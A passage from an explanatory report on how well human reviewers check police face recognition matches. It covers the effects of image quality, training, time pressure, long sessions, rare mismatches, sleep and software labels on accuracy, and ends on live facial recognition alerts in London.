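| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| Once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle error rate is calculated from the other statistics in the study. Sensitivity measures how well people can tell the two kinds of pair apart, regardless of whether they tend to answer "same" or "different". It is defined as:

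d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means people are guessing. Reviewers accepted 67% of the same-person pairs, so for the closest lookalikes the formula gives about 0.44 + 0.81 = 1.25, which matches the published 1.24 apart from rounding.

Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught 79% of the hardest false matches, compared with 91.5% of those in the easiest band, so the error rate more than doubled. They mistakenly write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half".

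A strict threshold still leaves fewer mistakes overall. Take a million comparisons between different people, and use the error rates from the easiest and hardest bands as a rough guide:

Threshold that allows one false match in 1,000: 1,000 false matches × 8.5% = 85 accepted

Threshold that allows one false match in 100,000: 10 false matches × 21% ≈ 2 accepted

A strict threshold lets far fewer cases through, but the reviewer is worse at judging them. A force may mistakenly expect the reviewer to catch the same share of errors as before.

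The share of lookalikes that reviewers accepted also varied by algorithm, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate when tested alone. In the hardest band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the lookalikes from two of the algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth (rates calculated from the published statistics). Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can check an algorithm's mistakes. The idea seems sensible, but three pairs per algorithm in each band are too few to rank products. One unusually convincing pair could make an algorithm look much worse, and testing 801 people on the same few pairs doesn't fix that.

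Several features of the experiment could have made its reviewers seem more accurate than police reviewers would be. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers more likely to answer "different", and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. The reviewers judged single pairs instead of lists. The lookalikes came from about 2,000 people, so a search of 16.5 million images can find closer matches. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse on resemblances rarer than one in a million, which they had too few photographs to test.

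### What if the picture is poor?

Merino and colleagues tested how small a face can be before people can no longer match it. They asked 100 untrained students and university employees to compare mugshots with reduced versions of other mugshots, measuring resolution by the number of pixels between the eyes. Each person judged 320 pairs and had up to 15 seconds for each. The researchers chose difficult pairs, such as different men with high similarity scores.

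| Pixels between the eyes | Correct answers | Correct when the men were different | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

For comparison, the National Physical Laboratory's images had about 200 pixels between the eyes. People could also answer "unsure", and the researchers recorded "unsure" when somebody ran out of time, so the scores below 50% don't mean that people would have done better by reversing their answers.

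Between 30 and 10 pixels, people lost almost all their ability to tell the pairs apart, but their average confidence fell by only about two points. An investigator therefore can't assume that a confident reviewer had a good enough picture. In the Williams case, the Michigan reviewer noted that the probe was poor but still listed several features it shared with Williams's photograph.

The time limit probably explains little of this, since people used less than six of their 15 seconds on average. But they were untrained, and each judged hundreds of pairs.

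Merino and colleagues ran a face recognition algorithm on the same pairs. At 10 pixels, where people were close to guessing, it was right 95.3% of the time, but at 5 pixels its accuracy fell to 26.6%. So for some poor images, the software may still find the right person, but a human reviewer can't reliably confirm the match by looking. Adding a second untrained reviewer would not restore the missing detail, so police need other evidence to corroborate the match.

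### How much better are specialists?

Trained examiners do better than untrained people in nearly every comparison. The Australian passport study included only seven examiners, too few to give a precise figure, but other tests also found that examiners did better. NIST reports that forensic examiners outperformed students and non-examiners who worked in face recognition on three tests of difficult pairs. UNSW (2018), White's university, reports that in a larger 2018 study examiners did best as a group, ahead of 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams also beat untrained people when one of the two faces was masked.

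Job title alone is a poor guide to accuracy, though. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a further test, and their accuracy didn't depend on their experience or training. In the 2015 study, individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%.

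It isn't clear how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training. Examiners may have learned to compare faces feature by feature, or people who were already good at comparing faces may have stayed in the job. Edakoth and colleagues cite evidence that teaching beginners to focus on particular features can improve their accuracy, but White and colleagues note that some recommended methods don't work. A short course may therefore do little to improve a police reviewer's accuracy.

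Super-recognisers, who need no special training, were also more accurate than students and fingerprint examiners in the 2018 study, according to Neuroscience News' *Man Versus Machine*, though individual scores varied widely. Nautilus reports that police in London, Berlin and Queensland have worked with super-recognisers, and that studies suggest the ability is largely inherited. If so, a force would gain more by testing its officers and giving this work to the best scorers than by training everyone.

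Specialists also need a usable picture and enough time. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. They were right on 94–99% of the pairs with the best images, but only 45–54% with the worst. White and colleagues note that examiners' advantage over students is clearest when they can look at the faces for longer, so a force that trains specialists and then gives them too many searches could lose part of the benefit.

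## What does time pressure do to a face comparison?

Short deadlines make people worse at comparing faces, but the effect is small unless they have only about a second per pair. Doing many comparisons in a row seems to do more harm, because people answer "same person" more often as they go on, even without a time limit.

### How did researchers test short deadlines?

In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) imitated a passport queue, because people at work more often have a queue of cases to get through than a fixed time for each one. With a queue, they can spend longer on a hard case if they hurry through the easy ones. The simplest test of time pressure, which takes each pair of faces away after a fixed number of seconds, doesn't allow this.

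Students saw two faces side by side and pressed one key for "same person" or another for "different people". Below the faces, a row of small figures showed how many pairs were left. The needle on a gauge moved from green to red when the student's average speed fell behind the target. The target was an average over 40 pairs, so a student could take eight seconds over one pair and make up the time later. The pictures were sharp and front-facing, and half of the 200 pairs showed the same person.

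In the first experiment, 20 students began with a target of ten seconds per pair, which then fell to eight, six, four and two. Another 20 did the reverse. Both orders were necessary because a student could do badly in the last set because of the short deadline or because of the 160 pairs before it. In the second experiment, three groups of 20 students each had a fixed target of four seconds, two seconds or one second.

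| Students | Correct with the longest target | Correct with the shortest target |
|---|---|---|
| 20, target getting shorter | 87% (10 seconds) | 84% (2 seconds) |
| 20, target getting longer | 90% (10 seconds) | 83% (2 seconds) |
| 60, same target throughout | 85.6% (4 seconds) | 75.5% (1 second) |

The group with two seconds per pair scored 85.4%, practically the same as the group with four. Only the one-second target seriously reduced accuracy, and six of the 20 students in that group couldn't keep up with it.

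When the time target got shorter, accuracy on same-person pairs stayed at about 85%, and students became less accurate only on different-person pairs. When it got longer, accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on same-person pairs but stayed at 86% on different-person pairs. There was no clear cut-off, as accuracy began to fall somewhere between eight seconds and two, depending on the order of the targets.

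The effect was small partly because the students answered in less than 2.5 seconds on average, even when the target was ten. Bindemann and colleagues suggest that the pairs may have been too easy, or that the students didn't want to prolong the session. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how well people compare two faces when they look at them for the full ten seconds.

### What if the photographs are harder to match?

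In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) used the same displays with harder pictures. Each pair combined a student ID photograph with a good portrait taken at least three months later. Only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at passport control. Eighty students had time targets that either fell from ten seconds to two or rose from two to ten. In a second experiment, with 16 different-person pairs, another 60 students had targets between two and eight seconds. If they fell behind, they got prompts that ended with "go faster!"

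Accuracy fell when the time target was four seconds or less. In the first experiment, students made about seven more errors per 100 pairs at four seconds than at ten. In the second, they made about five more at four seconds than at six. The short targets had little effect on same-person pairs, but students missed nearly half of the different-person pairs. Accuracy on those pairs was 58% at two seconds in the first experiment, and 54% at both four and two seconds in the second. Guessing would score 50%.

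Fysh and Bindemann suggest four seconds as a possible cut-off, but their results don't establish that five or six seconds is safe. The percentages are rough because each student saw only three or four different-person pairs at each time target, and students did no worse at two seconds than at four. They again answered early, taking about three seconds on average when they had eight.

### Why do people answer "same person" more often as they go on?

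Both studies also found a change that didn't depend on the deadline. Since some students had worked through the targets in reverse order, Fysh and Bindemann could average over the deadlines and compare the start of a session with its end:

| | First set of pairs | Last set of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (80 students)** | | |
| Same-person pairs correct | 66% | 81% |
| Different-person pairs correct | 74% | 53% |
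| **Second experiment (60 students)** | | |
| Same-person pairs correct | 67% | 76% |
| Different-person pairs correct | 63% | 54% |

By the end, students were better at accepting the right person and worse at rejecting the wrong one, although the fall from 63% to 54% could be due to chance. This is the pattern to expect if people become readier to say "same" without becoming worse at telling faces apart. Sensitivity (d′) should then stay the same, while a second statistic, the criterion (c), shows which answer they lean towards:

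c = −½ × [z(share of same-person pairs accepted) + z(share of different-person pairs accepted)]

A criterion of zero means that people lean neither way, and a negative one means that they lean towards "same". The averages for the 80 students give:

First set: d′ ≈ 1.06, c ≈ 0.12

Last set: d′ ≈ 0.95, c ≈ −0.40

Sensitivity hardly changed, and Fysh and Bindemann found no reliable difference when they calculated it for each student separately. The criterion, however, moved a long way towards "same". A short deadline mainly lowers sensitivity, but it can also shift the criterion. In the second experiment, students leaned towards "same" more with the four-second target than with the six-second one.

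Bindemann and colleagues' students also drifted towards "same", even though they saw equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs. This suggests that the other students weren't simply responding to the fact that most of their pairs matched.

Even without a deadline, students in one study became worse at recognising that two photos showed different people. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) gave them 1,000 comparisons, repeating the same 200 pairs five times. Half the pairs showed different people. Students began with just over 80% correct on both kinds of pair, but by the end their accuracy on different-person pairs was close to 50%. They also sped up unprompted. In one group, the first 200 comparisons took 17 minutes and the last 200 took less than ten.

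That group had a five-minute break after every 200 pairs, and a second group moved to another room instead. Neither measure stopped the drift, even though by the end the first group was resting one minute for every two minutes of work. Each group had only 25 students, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The cause of the drift is unknown. Ordinary tiredness seems unlikely, because the breaks should then have helped. Bindemann and colleagues note that people stop drifting if they learn after each pair whether they were right. This remedy is hard to use in real work because nobody knows the right answer, as The Conversation points out about passport control.

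For police, the drift is the more worrying of the two effects, because it gives investigators more names of innocent people. Suppose that a reviewer makes 100 comparisons, and that ten of them show the right person. At the accuracy of the 80 students, the reviewer would accept:

Start of the session: 10 × 66% ≈ 7 right people and 90 × 26% ≈ 23 wrong ones

End of the session: 10 × 81% ≈ 8 right people and 90 × 47% ≈ 42 wrong ones

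One extra correct match would come with 19 extra false ones. The real numbers should be lower, since a reviewer normally picks at most one face from each list. Giving the reviewer more time per face wouldn't necessarily help, because the drift comes from the number of comparisons, not the deadline.

### What happens when wrong matches are rare?

People may also start to expect whichever answer is more common. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) varied how often a photograph and an ID picture showed different people. When half of the pairs were mismatched, participants missed about 25% of the mismatches. When only a tenth were mismatched, they missed nearly 50%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. The high miss rates persisted when the researchers tried to make people slow down,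 according to a press release on Medical Xpress (2014). Haste may therefore not have been the main cause.

Other studies differ on the size of this effect. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper, cites two that found no significant difference in performance when different-person pairs were rare, and several in which people leaned towards the more common answer. In *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, whether matching or non-matching pairs made up the 20%. The effect seems to extend to professionals, as security staff in *When experience does not promote expertise* failed to detect rare fake IDs.

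"Same" is rarely the right answer on a candidate list. If the shop thief appears at most once among 50 candidates, a reviewer who rejects every face will be right about at least 49 of them. The rarity of matches should therefore make reviewers too ready to reject candidates, which would protect innocent people but let the thief go. This works against the drift towards "same", and no experiment has shown which effect would be stronger in police work.

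Once somebody has picked a candidate, a colleague who checks the pick no longer sees the obvious non-matches. If most picks turn out to be right, the colleague may come to expect the next one to be right too. Wrong matches can be even rarer with live face recognition, at about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts, so an officer could go for months without seeing one. Papesh and Goldinger's participants did worst when mismatches were rare.

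### What would long shifts and overtime do?

A long shift could do harm in two ways: the reviewer makes more comparisons, and the reviewer may be short of sleep.

In the experiments, students drifted within 200 pairs, which took them about a quarter of an hour. Cheshire's three reviewers handled about 14 cases per working day in the summer of 2024. If each case meant one list and two people checked it, each person looked at about nine lists a day. With 20 candidates per list, that would be 180 comparisons, nearly as many as the students made, but spread over a whole day with other work in between. Because the students worked in a single session, their results don't show whether the drift wears off after a break or overnight. If it does, a reviewer who clears a backlog in one session is at greater risk than one who does the same number of searches over a week.

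The best evidence on sleep comes from *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep* (Beattie, Walsh and colleagues, 2016), which tested 102 visitors at a science centre on a 40-pair version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test. The 25 visitors with symptoms of insomnia were slightly less accurate than good sleepers, mainly because they judged more pairs of different people to be the same person. They were also more confident when they were wrong.

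In a second experiment, 25 people who had slept about five hours a night for three nights made more errors than 25 people who had slept about eight. This time the extra errors were mainly on same-person pairs, which the short sleepers wrongly judged to be different people. They were as confident as the others and took no longer to answer.

People who sleep badly seem to make more mistakes without noticing, but the two experiments differ on which mistakes. They also don't prove that lack of sleep is the cause. Beattie and colleagues compared people who already slept well or badly, rather than keeping anyone awake, and note that anxiety or low mood could explain some of the difference. The participants also weren't police officers on night shifts. Still, American police chiefs report heavy overtime to cover staff shortages, and a force would be unwise to assume that a tired reviewer will realise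 they need a second opinion.

### Which police work do these experiments resemble?

The experiments resemble some police tasks much more than others:

| Task | Time available | Main differences from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a live alert | Seconds | The officer sees the actual person and knows that the software has flagged them |
| Searching a face in the street | Perhaps a minute or two | The officer can ask questions or take another photograph |
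| Checking a colleague's pick | Depends on workload | Somebody has already judged it a match |
| Choosing from a candidate list | Depends on workload | There are many faces to compare with one probe, which may be a poor picture |
| Deciding whether to arrest | Often hours or days | Other evidence should count for more than the face |

Live alerts have the deadlines most like those in experiments on time pressure, but the officer also has the software's answer, which can also change the judgement. Checking a colleague's pick is the comparison most like the experimental task, because it involves a single pair of photographs.

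The experimental conditions are less like those of reviewers with a candidate list, who are the main concern in retrospective searches and may have several minutes. But several minutes for a list can still mean only a few seconds for each face. At the three seconds that Fysh and Bindemann's students typically took, a reviewer would get through 50 candidates in two and a half minutes. A queue of waiting searches could also have much the same effect as the row of figures on the students' screens.

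None of these deadline experiments used lists. White and colleagues tested passport staff with lists but gave them all the same time limit, and Heyer and colleagues let participants set their own pace, so neither study shows what a longer or shorter limit would do.

*Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh, 2017) reviews a study in which blurring one photograph cut accuracy on same-person pairs by 16% but made little difference to different-person pairs. Reviewers working from a grainy CCTV still may therefore lean towards "different" at first, so the drift towards "same" might be less dangerous than it is with clear photographs.

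Other features of police work would make errors more likely. Fysh also describes an experiment in which people compared a face with one in a passport frame, next to a name and date of birth. They became about 8% worse at recognising when the faces belonged to different people, and more inclined to answer "same". Bindemann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a six-second limit did not reduce accuracy when people had only faces to compare, but did when they also had to check details such as age, height or address. A police reviewer may see a candidate's name and arrest history beside the photograph, and a reviewer in a hurry has less time to take in both.

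It is also unclear how far results from students apply to trained staff. Bindemann and colleagues note that passport officers take substantially longer than students to decide but are no more accurate, so extra time doesn't seem to help them. Specialists do seem to benefit from it. In a test described by UNSW (2015), 27 forensic examiners improved more than the other participants when they had 30 seconds instead of two. Bindemann and colleagues point out that the two-second round always came first and used the same pairs, so practice could explain part of the improvement, though practice alone doesn't explain why the examiners gained more than the others.

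Wirth and Carbon (2017), in *An easy game for frauds*, studied how professional experience and time pressure affect passport matching. That task is closer to checking a match a colleague has picked than to choosing from a list of 50 lookalikes. For an investigator who already has a name, a few more seconds with the photographs matter less than the hours it takes to find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. No face-matching experiment measures the effect of losing those hours.

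## Does the software's answer sway the person checking it?

In experiments, people are more likely to accept two faces as the same person when the pair is labeled a match, even if they know that some labels are wrong. The effect ranges from a few percentage points to almost 40, and it seems to grow as people learn to trust the labels. Whether time pressure makes the effect worse is much less certain, because few researchers have combined deadlines with machine advice.

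### Why would a reviewer trust the software too much?

Psychologists have usually studied two problems separately: complacency, in which people don't monitor a system closely enough, and automation bias, in which they go along with its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

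This part of the theory concerns workload more than deadlines. A reviewer who runs searches between phone calls and witness statements has a reason to neglect the one task a machine seems to have done already. Passport control can create the same conditions. *Human-computer interaction in face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports that one officer may have to supervise up to seven automatic gates at once.

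A suggestion can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A reviewer comparing the software's top candidate with a shop thief may look for features the two faces share, such as heavy eyebrows and a similar hairline. Without the suggestion, the reviewer might have noticed first that the ears are different. Anchoring can affect even people who are paying full attention, so more time wouldn't necessarily remove it.

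Finally, responsibility can feel shared. The reviewer may assume that the investigator will catch any mistake, while the investigator assumes that the software or the reviewer already has. This is plausible in a police force, but the experiments described here can't test it, because each participant worked alone and nobody acted on the answers.

If labels distract people from the faces, their sensitivity (d′) should fall. If labels act as anchors, sensitivity should stay the same while the criterion (c) shifts towards the label's answer.

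### What happens when a label says "same"?

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments with 30 students in each. The students compared 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed the same person. Each pair had a coloured label next to it reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

In the first experiment, the students had to ignore the labels. In the second, they knew that most labels were right and that they should still check each pair carefully. The third was designed to build trust. None of the first 140 pairs had a wrong label, and for the first 70 the students learned after each answer whether it was correct.

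| Instructions | Fall in accuracy with a wrong label, same-person pairs | Fall in accuracy with a wrong label, different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Check the labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Check the labels, after 140 pairs without a wrong one | 25 points | 39 points |

The drops in accuracy are relative to pairs with the correct label. In the second experiment, students got 70% of different-person pairs right when the label was "different" but only 48% when it was "same", about what they would have scored by guessing. Ignoring the labels reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

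The 39-point fall is the least certain number in the table because it depends on only 30 answers. Each student saw just one wrongly labelled different-person pair after the trust-building stage. But across both kinds of pair, wrong labels caused reliably more errors in the third experiment than in the first. The second experiment's result was in between and didn't differ reliably from either.

The students in the second experiment overruled nearly a quarter of the correct labels, perhaps because they had seen obvious mistakes early on and become suspicious. A police reviewer who has used good software for a year is probably more like the students in the third experiment.

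Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether labels distract people or change how much resemblance they require before judging two faces to be the same person. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, half of them showing the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw every pair marked "same person" or "different people", with the labels swapped between two versions of the survey so that each pair appeared with both.

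| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels had no reliable effect on how well people could tell the faces apart (sensitivity), but people accepted a weaker resemblance when the label was "same person" (a shift in criterion). This fits anchoring better than distraction. But the volunteers had no time limit, only a dozen pairs to judge, and no other work to do, so the experiment can't rule out the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey found in people with several tasks.

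Half of the volunteers with labels believed that a computer had produced them, and the other half believed that a person had. The labels swayed both groups about equally, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted computers. The gap in false acceptances between the two labels was 8.7 percentage points in the group that believed in a computer and 8.3 in the other. A second reviewer who knows which candidate a colleague picked may therefore be swayed as much as the first reviewer was by the software. Cheshire's independent checks should avoid this.

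Edakoth and colleagues deliberately hid the software's answer from their reviewers, who still accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes. We can estimate roughly what a label would have added. The share of different-person pairs that people accept is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. For the closest lookalikes, d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.18. If a "same" label lowered c by 0.11, as it did for Howard and colleagues' volunteers, then:

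Without a label: Φ(−0.62 − 0.18) = Φ(−0.80) ≈ 21%

With a "same" label: Φ(−0.62 − 0.07) = Φ(−0.69) ≈ 25%

Four extra false acceptances per 100 lookalikes is a modest increase, but it may underestimate the effect in police work because Howard and colleagues' labels were right only half the time and people had little reason to trust them.

### Do scores, rankings and criminal records have the same effect?

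A candidate list ranks faces, normally without labelling any of them "same person", and may also show similarity scores and arrest histories. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) attached such details to candidates at random.

Researchers asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two simulated searches. Each search had a surveillance picture from a real investigation and three candidates, who were lookalikes the researchers had found online. The participants had no time limit and could answer that none of the three was the perpetrator. In one search, the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the military.

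| Detail attached at random | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked somebody |
|---|---|---|
| **Search with scores** | | |
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| **Search with biographical details** | | |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

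A high score made a candidate's face look more similar to the perpetrator's, but it didn't make people more likely to pick that candidate. People were more likely to pick a candidate with a criminal record, who received about half of the picks. This supports the worry that reviewers may choose by criminal history instead of by face.

The experiment doesn't prove that records are more dangerous than scores. All the faces in the search with scores were white and all those in the search with records were Black, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to identify, and difficult judgements are easier to bias. The scores were also all fairly high, so even 84 may have looked like a good match to anyone who read it as a percentage. The candidate with the perfect alibi still got a quarter of the picks, and only 14% of participants passed the attention check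 at the end, which suggests that many didn't read the details closely.

All of the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants picked somebody in the search with scores and 57% did in the search with biographical details. The random details help explain which candidates participants picked, but they can't explain why so many participants picked anyone.

The best evidence on ranking comes from fingerprints, where police also search databases and compare the results by eye. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the search results before giving them to professional fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Even professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from this. The Australian passport experiments showed the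 faces in random order, so their error rates don't reflect any effect of ranking. If the faces were ranked as usual, reviewers would probably find the right person more often when the software put him first, and pick the top lookalike more often when he was missing.

Advice also seems to sway people more when the comparison is difficult. In earlier studies that Stewart and Kukucka cite, irrelevant case information affected examiners more when a fingerprint was hard to judge or a bite mark was incomplete. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a similar effect when masks partly hid faces. A grainy CCTV still could also make the checker rely more on the software's answer.

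### Isn't it sensible to rely on accurate software?

The software's answer often sways the person checking it. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people did better with accurate advice, and would have done better still if they had followed it more often. Their participants, all living in the UK, compared 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84. For the second set, some also saw the computer's answer, "same" or "different", and knew that the computer was right 97.6% of the time.

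In the first experiment, the 53 people who had the software's help improved from 75% to 83%, while the 46 without it stayed at 75%. Anyone who had copied all the software's answers would have scored 97.6%. In all five experiments, people with accurate advice improved on their own scores but did worse than the software alone. Software can also help people spot rare mismatches, which they tend to miss without it, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

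People were less accurate when the computer's advice was wrong. Carragher and Hancock based the advice on a real algorithm, but it had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so they created mistakes by assigning wrong answers to the pairs it had found hardest. When the computer wrongly answered "same", people's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than others had scored on those pairs without help. The group without advice scored about three points lower than that same baseline. The size of the larger fall is uncertain because only two different-person pairs had a wrong answer, and each participant saw just one of them. In a later experiment, the computer made its mistakes on pairs that over 89% of people judged correctly without help, and participants still often failed to correct it.

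Average accuracy can therefore rise while people catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer makes 1,000 comparisons and that the software is wrong on 20 of them. Alone, the reviewer is right 75% of the time on every kind of pair. With the software's answer, accuracy rises to 84% when the software is right but falls to 60% when it is wrong:

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer who sees the answer | Reviewer who always follows it |
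|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the software is right (980 pairs) | 735 | 823 | 980 |
| Correct when the software is wrong (20 pairs) | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Total correct | 750 | 835 | 980 |

The reviewer who sees the software's answer gets 85 more pairs right but misses eight of the software's mistakes instead of five. Some of the extra correct answers would protect innocent people, because the software had correctly judged two lookalikes to be different people. Following the software every time would get the most comparisons right, but the human check would then achieve nothing, and a police force would be wrong to describe it as protection against the software's mistakes.

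The argument for relying on the software is also weaker for a candidate list than for a single pair. Carragher and Hancock's computer gave an answer for each pair and was right 97.6% of the time. A candidate list only ranks faces, and the right one may not be among them. If half of all searches are for people whom the police have never photographed, the top candidate can't be right more than half the time, however good the software is. Tests in which the software finds the right person in 99% of searches are a good reason to trust the ranking when the shop thief is in the gallery, but they don't measure how likely he is to be there.

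Reviewers might do better if they knew when to trust the software. In another of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people saw a similarity score along with each answer, and their accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The gain was slightly larger than with the answer alone, although the two experiments used different people. This doesn't contradict Stewart and Kukucka's result, because their scores were random and could only mislead, while real scores carry some information.

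In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who were good at comparing faces on their own gained no more or less from the computer's advice than people who were bad at it. So a force that selects reviewers for their skill with faces may get better judgements, but it shouldn't assume that these reviewers will be better at deciding when to overrule the software.

Carragher and Hancock also note that when researchers have collected judgements from people and software separately and then averaged them, the averages have been more accurate than either alone. This suggests that part of the problem is the order of work, because a reviewer who sees the software's answer first can no longer give a fully independent opinion.

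### Does time pressure make people rely on the software more?

The face-matching experiments with labels and scores didn't vary how much time people had, so they don't show whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow the software. It plausibly does, because a person with two seconds has less time to form an opinion and more reason to rely on the software's. Howard and colleagues write that, under time constraints, a false match by the software would make people less likely to catch the error. They cite Fysh and Bindemann, who showed that labels sway people but didn't test the labels with different deadlines.

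More direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice moved an expert's estimate across a threshold of 25% in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these cases, correct advice fixed a mistake. In the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, wrong advice moved the estimate from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side. The rate of these errors was about the same with and without time pressure.

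Time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth. Both findings are tentative because the researchers had too little usable data for statistical tests and reported only descriptive figures. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often experts followed wrong advice when they got it.

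The finding about larger errors is hard to apply to faces, because an estimate of tumour cells can be slightly or badly wrong, while a candidate either is the shop thief or isn't. If the steady 7% is the better guide, deadlines might not make reviewers accept many more wrong suggestions. But the tasks differ, and the experts recorded their own estimate before they saw the advice. A police reviewer usually sees the candidate list first, which may give the software more influence over a hurried decision.

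Time pressure could weaken the human check even if people relied on the software no more than before. Short deadlines make people worse at telling faces apart, so a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong. Relying more on accurate software would then be sensible on average, but it would not help a person the software had mistaken for someone else.

Long sessions are a separate risk, because people answer "same" more often as they go on. Carragher and Hancock also found this drift, and it was equally strong with and without the computer's answers. But their computer answered "different" as often as "same", whereas police software returns only possible matches. Nobody seems to have tested whether a long run of possible matches would strengthen the drift.

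The evidence on workload is stronger in one respect, because Parasuraman and Manzey based their conclusion about competing tasks on a review of many studies. But those studies covered automation in general. An experiment for police would give reviewers realistic candidate lists, with and without the software's ranking, and vary the time limit and the amount of other work. Many of the lists would need to omit the right person, because trusting the software on those lists can only do harm.

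### What happens when officers have seconds to act on an alert?

Live face recognition gives police machine advice under a real deadline. Its alerts resemble the "same" label in the experiments more closely than candidate lists do, because each alert links one passer-by to one person on the watchlist.

Trusting the alerts would have been a mistake in the early London trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the Metropolitan Police's trials and published an independent review in 2019. They could confirm only eight of 42 matches (19%) as correct, according to *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025). The other 34 were not necessarily all wrong, and the figure doesn't show how many of the software's matches officers believed.

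The alerts have since become far more reliable. In 2024–25, all but ten of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct. The comparison with 2019 is rough because Fussey and Murray counted only matches they could confirm, but the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation. An officer who believed every alert could have stopped several wrong people for each right one in the early trials, but would rarely have been wrong in 2024–25.

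Such a good record makes trust reasonable, but it also creates the conditions in which Fysh and Bindemann's students were worst at catching wrong labels. Those students saw 112 correct labels before the first wrong one. False alerts were even rarer in London, and they were spread over many officers, some of whom may never have seen one. The students also learned whether their first 70 answers were right, much as an officer learns from a stop that the alert was correct.

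Ten false alerts in a year are few, and an officer can ask the person for a name or an identity card, but the officer can still misjudge whether the faces match. Passport officers comparing photographs with the person in front of them accepted 14% of the wrong photographs, even without software telling them that the faces matched. At that rate, officers would wrongly accept one or two of the ten false alerts, or all ten if they trusted every alert.

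Even an officer who intends to check an alert may need to stop the person first, so a false alert can do harm before anyone can correct it. In 2024, live face recognition in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, as a suspect. Canmetin and colleagues report that police then subjected him to a stop described as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

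## How often do police act on a candidate without other evidence?

Nobody knows how often police act on a face recognition match without other evidence, because few forces record what happens after a search. American reporters found arrests made without other evidence in 15 of the 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to assess. Inspectors in England and Wales found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match. Neither finding gives a rate per search or per arrest.

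### How common is it in the United States?

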